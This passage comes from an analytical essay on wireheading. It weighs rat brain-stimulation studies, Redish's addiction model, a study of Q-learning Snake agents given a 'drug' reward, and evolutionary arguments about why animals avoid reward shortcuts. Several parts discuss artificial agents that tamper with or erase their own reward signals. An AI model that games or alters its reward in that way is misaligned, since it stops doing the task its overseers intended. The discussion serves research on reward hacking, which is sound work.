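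An early electrode study also fits poorly with the idea that stimulation feels like satisfaction. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) found that every rat that began to eat when its hypothalamus was stimulated also pressed at a high rate to stimulate itself there. If the current had produced the contentment of a full stomach, it should have made the rats eat less. Stimulation at other sites may still be pleasant, as the woman's erotic sensations were at first, but a high rate of pressing isn't enough to show that it is.

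The argument about artificial agents doesn't depend on whether anything feels good, but the distinction between wanting and liking still matters to it because a brain has no single wire that obviously carries the reward signal. An electrode might raise the reward itself, or it might change what the animal has learned to expect from pressing the lever, which is closer to tampering with stored values.

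### A prediction error that learning cannot cancel

In 2004 Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, built a model of addiction around the second possibility. Ordinary value learning stops when the prediction error falls to zero. Many neuroscientists think that brief bursts of dopamine carry this error. Cocaine raises dopamine directly, so Redish supposed that it adds an error that no amount of learning can remove. For a drug that follows after a delay of d, the error is

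δ = max(γᵈ[R + V(next)] − V(now) + D, D),

where R is the drug's ordinary reward, V(now) and V(next) are the values of the situations before and after the drug, and D is the artificial surge. As usual, the learner adds αδ to V(now).

In a simple case, the drug follows immediately and the episode then ends, so there is no discounting and V(next) is 0. Here α is 0.1, while R = 1 and D = 0.025 come from one of Redish's simulations. The first dose gives an error of 1.025 and raises the value from 0 to 0.1025. The second gives an error of 0.9225 and raises it to about 0.195. After 36 doses the value has passed 1, so the learner expects more than the ordinary reward provides. But the error can't fall below 0.025, so every further dose adds 0.0025 to the value.

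| Experiences | Value of an ordinary reward of 1 | Value of the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 2.16 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 3.41 |

After about 436 doses, the learner values the drug above an ordinary reward of 2, although the drug's own reward is only 1. The minimum error causes this. If the drug only added 0.025 to each reward, its value would settle at 1.025 and the learner's choices would hardly change.

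The model explains how addiction can develop gradually without any change in the strength of the drug's effect. It also allows for addicts who still respond to incentives, since a large enough alternative reward can outweigh the drug, especially early in the addiction. This may be why vouchers help some cocaine users to stop. In Redish's simulations, raising the cost reduced drug-taking about half as steeply as it reduced the pursuit of natural rewards.

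Redish thought values were highly unlikely to grow without limit in reality, because the brain adapts to repeated drug use. He ran a version of the model in which each dose reduced the effect of all rewards and surges by 1%. With the figures used here, the surges could add at most 0.25 to the drug's value, however many doses the learner took.

One prediction held up well. After training, a natural reward causes a burst of dopamine only at the cue that announces it, while cocaine should cause one at the cue and another when the drug arrives. Redish cites an experiment that found both bursts in rats. A second prediction concerned blocking, on which Byrnes's account of learned desires relies. If a tone already predicts food and a light then appears with it, the light would gain no value. With cocaine, the light should still gain value, because the drug always leaves an error to learn from.

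Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this with rats in 2007 and found that blocking did occur with cocaine. This is evidence against the model's central assumption, at least for rats under those conditions. It is weaker evidence against a very small surge. With D = 0.025, the light would gain only 0.0025 per pairing, which a short experiment could easily miss. But a surge too small to detect would also take a long time to produce addiction.

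If Redish's account is even roughly right, addiction is nearly the opposite of what happens to the agent with constant reward. That agent has no prediction errors and values all its options equally, while the addict's error never reaches zero and the drug's value keeps rising relative to the other options. Redish notes that addicts find drugs in very flexible ways, so they still choose means to an end. He also calls the result irrational, because the learner comes to reject larger rewards in favor of a smaller one, which a reward maximizer would not do.

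### Addicted snakes

Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried to apply this model to artificial agents. They trained Q-learners with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 to play Snake, a game in which a snake grows as it eats seeds and dies if it hits a wall or itself. The grid had 64 squares and the snake began with a length of 4. Each seed gave a reward of 20 and made the snake one square longer. They also added a "drug" fruit that gave k times as much reward but made the snake u squares longer, so that it would be harder to steer.

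| Experiment | Reward from a drug | Growth from a drug |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 30 | 4 squares |
| Third | 120 | 8 squares |

Behzadan and colleagues repeated the training 20 times for each experiment, for up to 22,000 iterations, and then ran 100 test games. The baseline agents scored highest and ate few drugs, mostly by accident. In the other two experiments, the agents' play stabilized at a worse level, and they ate slightly more drugs than seeds. That difference was not significant, and the researchers accept that the agents may just have learned a mediocre, balanced strategy.

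These results are weak evidence of addiction. The drug in the game is an ordinary large reward. It lacks the minimum prediction error that Redish's model depends on, so its value would stop rising once the agent had learned it. Eating the drug could also have been the better choice given how the agents discounted future rewards. With γ = 0.9, a seed every five steps forever is worth about 29, while a drug in the third experiment gives 120 immediately. Eating it looks like a mistake only if rewards are added up over the whole game without discounting. Drugs also made the snake longer in the second and third experiments but not in the baseline, so a more crowded grid could explain part of the drop in scores.

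The mathematical condition does not fit the experiments either. Behzadan and colleagues derive a condition that is sufficient for addictive behavior:

(k − 1)/γ > n² − L₀,

where n² is the number of squares and L₀ is the starting length. The right side is 60. They describe the third experiment as meeting this condition, but with k = 6 the left side is only about 5.6. To meet it, k would have to exceed 55. A second condition requires u to be larger than k, so one drug would then fill almost the whole grid. Addictive behavior could still appear below this threshold, since the condition is sufficient and not necessary, but the experiments did not test it.

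### Did evolution select against wireheading?

The evolutionary argument on LessWrong needs at least three premises:

1. Some ancestors of today's animals were pure reinforcement learners that could reach their reward directly.
2. Doing so lowered their fitness, meaning the number of offspring they left.
3. More complicated motives prevented this and spread for that reason.

The brain-stimulation experiments support part of the second premise, because an animal that starves at a lever leaves no more offspring. They give little support to the first, because people built the lever and a rat cannot implant an electrode in its own hypothalamus. Tomasik (2014), in an essay on wireheading that he calls speculative, suggests that simple organisms don't fake their rewards because they are too dumb to know how. They might still come across a drug by accident. If that happened often enough, selection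 would favor animals that did not find the drug very rewarding.

Selection would remove wireheaders "very quickly", as the participant expected, only if the shortcut was common. Suppose that one animal in a thousand carries a trait that protects it, and that unprotected animals that find the shortcut die without offspring. If half of the unprotected animals find it in each generation, the trait reaches half the population in about ten generations. If 1% find it, this takes about 690 generations, and if one in 100,000 finds it, about 690,000. The trait must also prevent a greater loss of offspring than it causes. If only 1% of animals ever find the shortcut, a motive that reduces the average number of offspring by 2% won't spread as a defence against it.

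The third premise faces a more direct difficulty. Rats already have hunger, thirst, fear and the other motives that are supposed to protect them, and some still starved when they had a lever. People have moral values and care about their families, and the woman with the thalamic electrode still neglected her family. Rich motives therefore don't reliably protect an animal from a strong enough shortcut, though they may help against weaker ones. Robinson and Berridge write that 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and that many who abuse drugs in their teens or twenties stop by their thirties or forties. These figures don't show which motives made the difference, however, and Robinson and Berridge attribute much of the variation to how easily a person's dopamine system becomes sensitized.

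A plausible reason for animals' complicated motives, other than protection from wireheading, is that animals need several things that can't replace each other, such as food and water. If the reward from each resource shrinks as the need for it is met, an animal will move from one resource to the next. Tomasik points out that without satiation or boredom, it might exploit a single source until it died of exhaustion or thirst. This could happen even if every source of reward met a real need.

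Olds's rats showed traces of such separate drives. At some electrode sites, hungry rats pressed more than full ones. At others, the rate depended on male sex hormones, and in one castrated rat pressing stopped when the hormone ran low and returned after an injection. Sites that responded strongly to one drive tended to show a drop in response to the other. In 2014 Keramati and Gutkin built a model on this principle, in which an action's reward is how much closer it brings the body to its ideal state. Metoyer's artificial satiation reward works the same way, but his reset action shows the limit of this approach, because an agent that can directly erase its needs no longer has to satisfy them. The rats that kept pressing at hypothalamic sites may likewise have bypassed whatever normally signals that an animal has had enough.

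Reflexes are another alternative, and probably an older one. Tomasik suggests that animals first had fixed responses to stimuli, then learned from reward, and later acted on beliefs about the world. On this account, evolution added reward learning to animals that already had ways of staying alive, so selection may never have had a population of pure reinforcement learners to remove. Another LessWrong participant similarly suggested that our intelligence rests on layers of reflexive behavior. Reflexes can also interrupt a learned habit, as sleep may have done after the rat's 26 hours at the pedal.

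Selection can also change what counts as rewarding without changing how an animal learns. In 1991 Ackley and Littman simulated creatures that inherited two networks. One scored how good a situation was, and its scores served as rewards to train the other, which chose actions. The populations that could both evolve and learn did best. Singh and colleagues later searched for the reward function that would lead a learner to the highest fitness, and found that rewarding something other than fitness itself often worked better. An animal that enjoys sugar, novelty and the company of its young could therefore still be a pure reinforcement learner, whose values look complicated because its reward function is complicated.

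These simulations don't test the LessWrong argument, because the creatures had no way to tamper with their own rewards. In Ackley and Littman's world, learning could not alter the inherited network that evaluated situations, just as EURISKO's heuristics could not alter the code Lenat had protected. A proper test would let learning alter that network in some populations but not in others. If several drives evolved only in the populations that could tamper, that would support the participant's explanation. If those populations instead evolved better protection for the network, that would suggest that animals avoid wireheading mainly because they can't alter their own reward systems.
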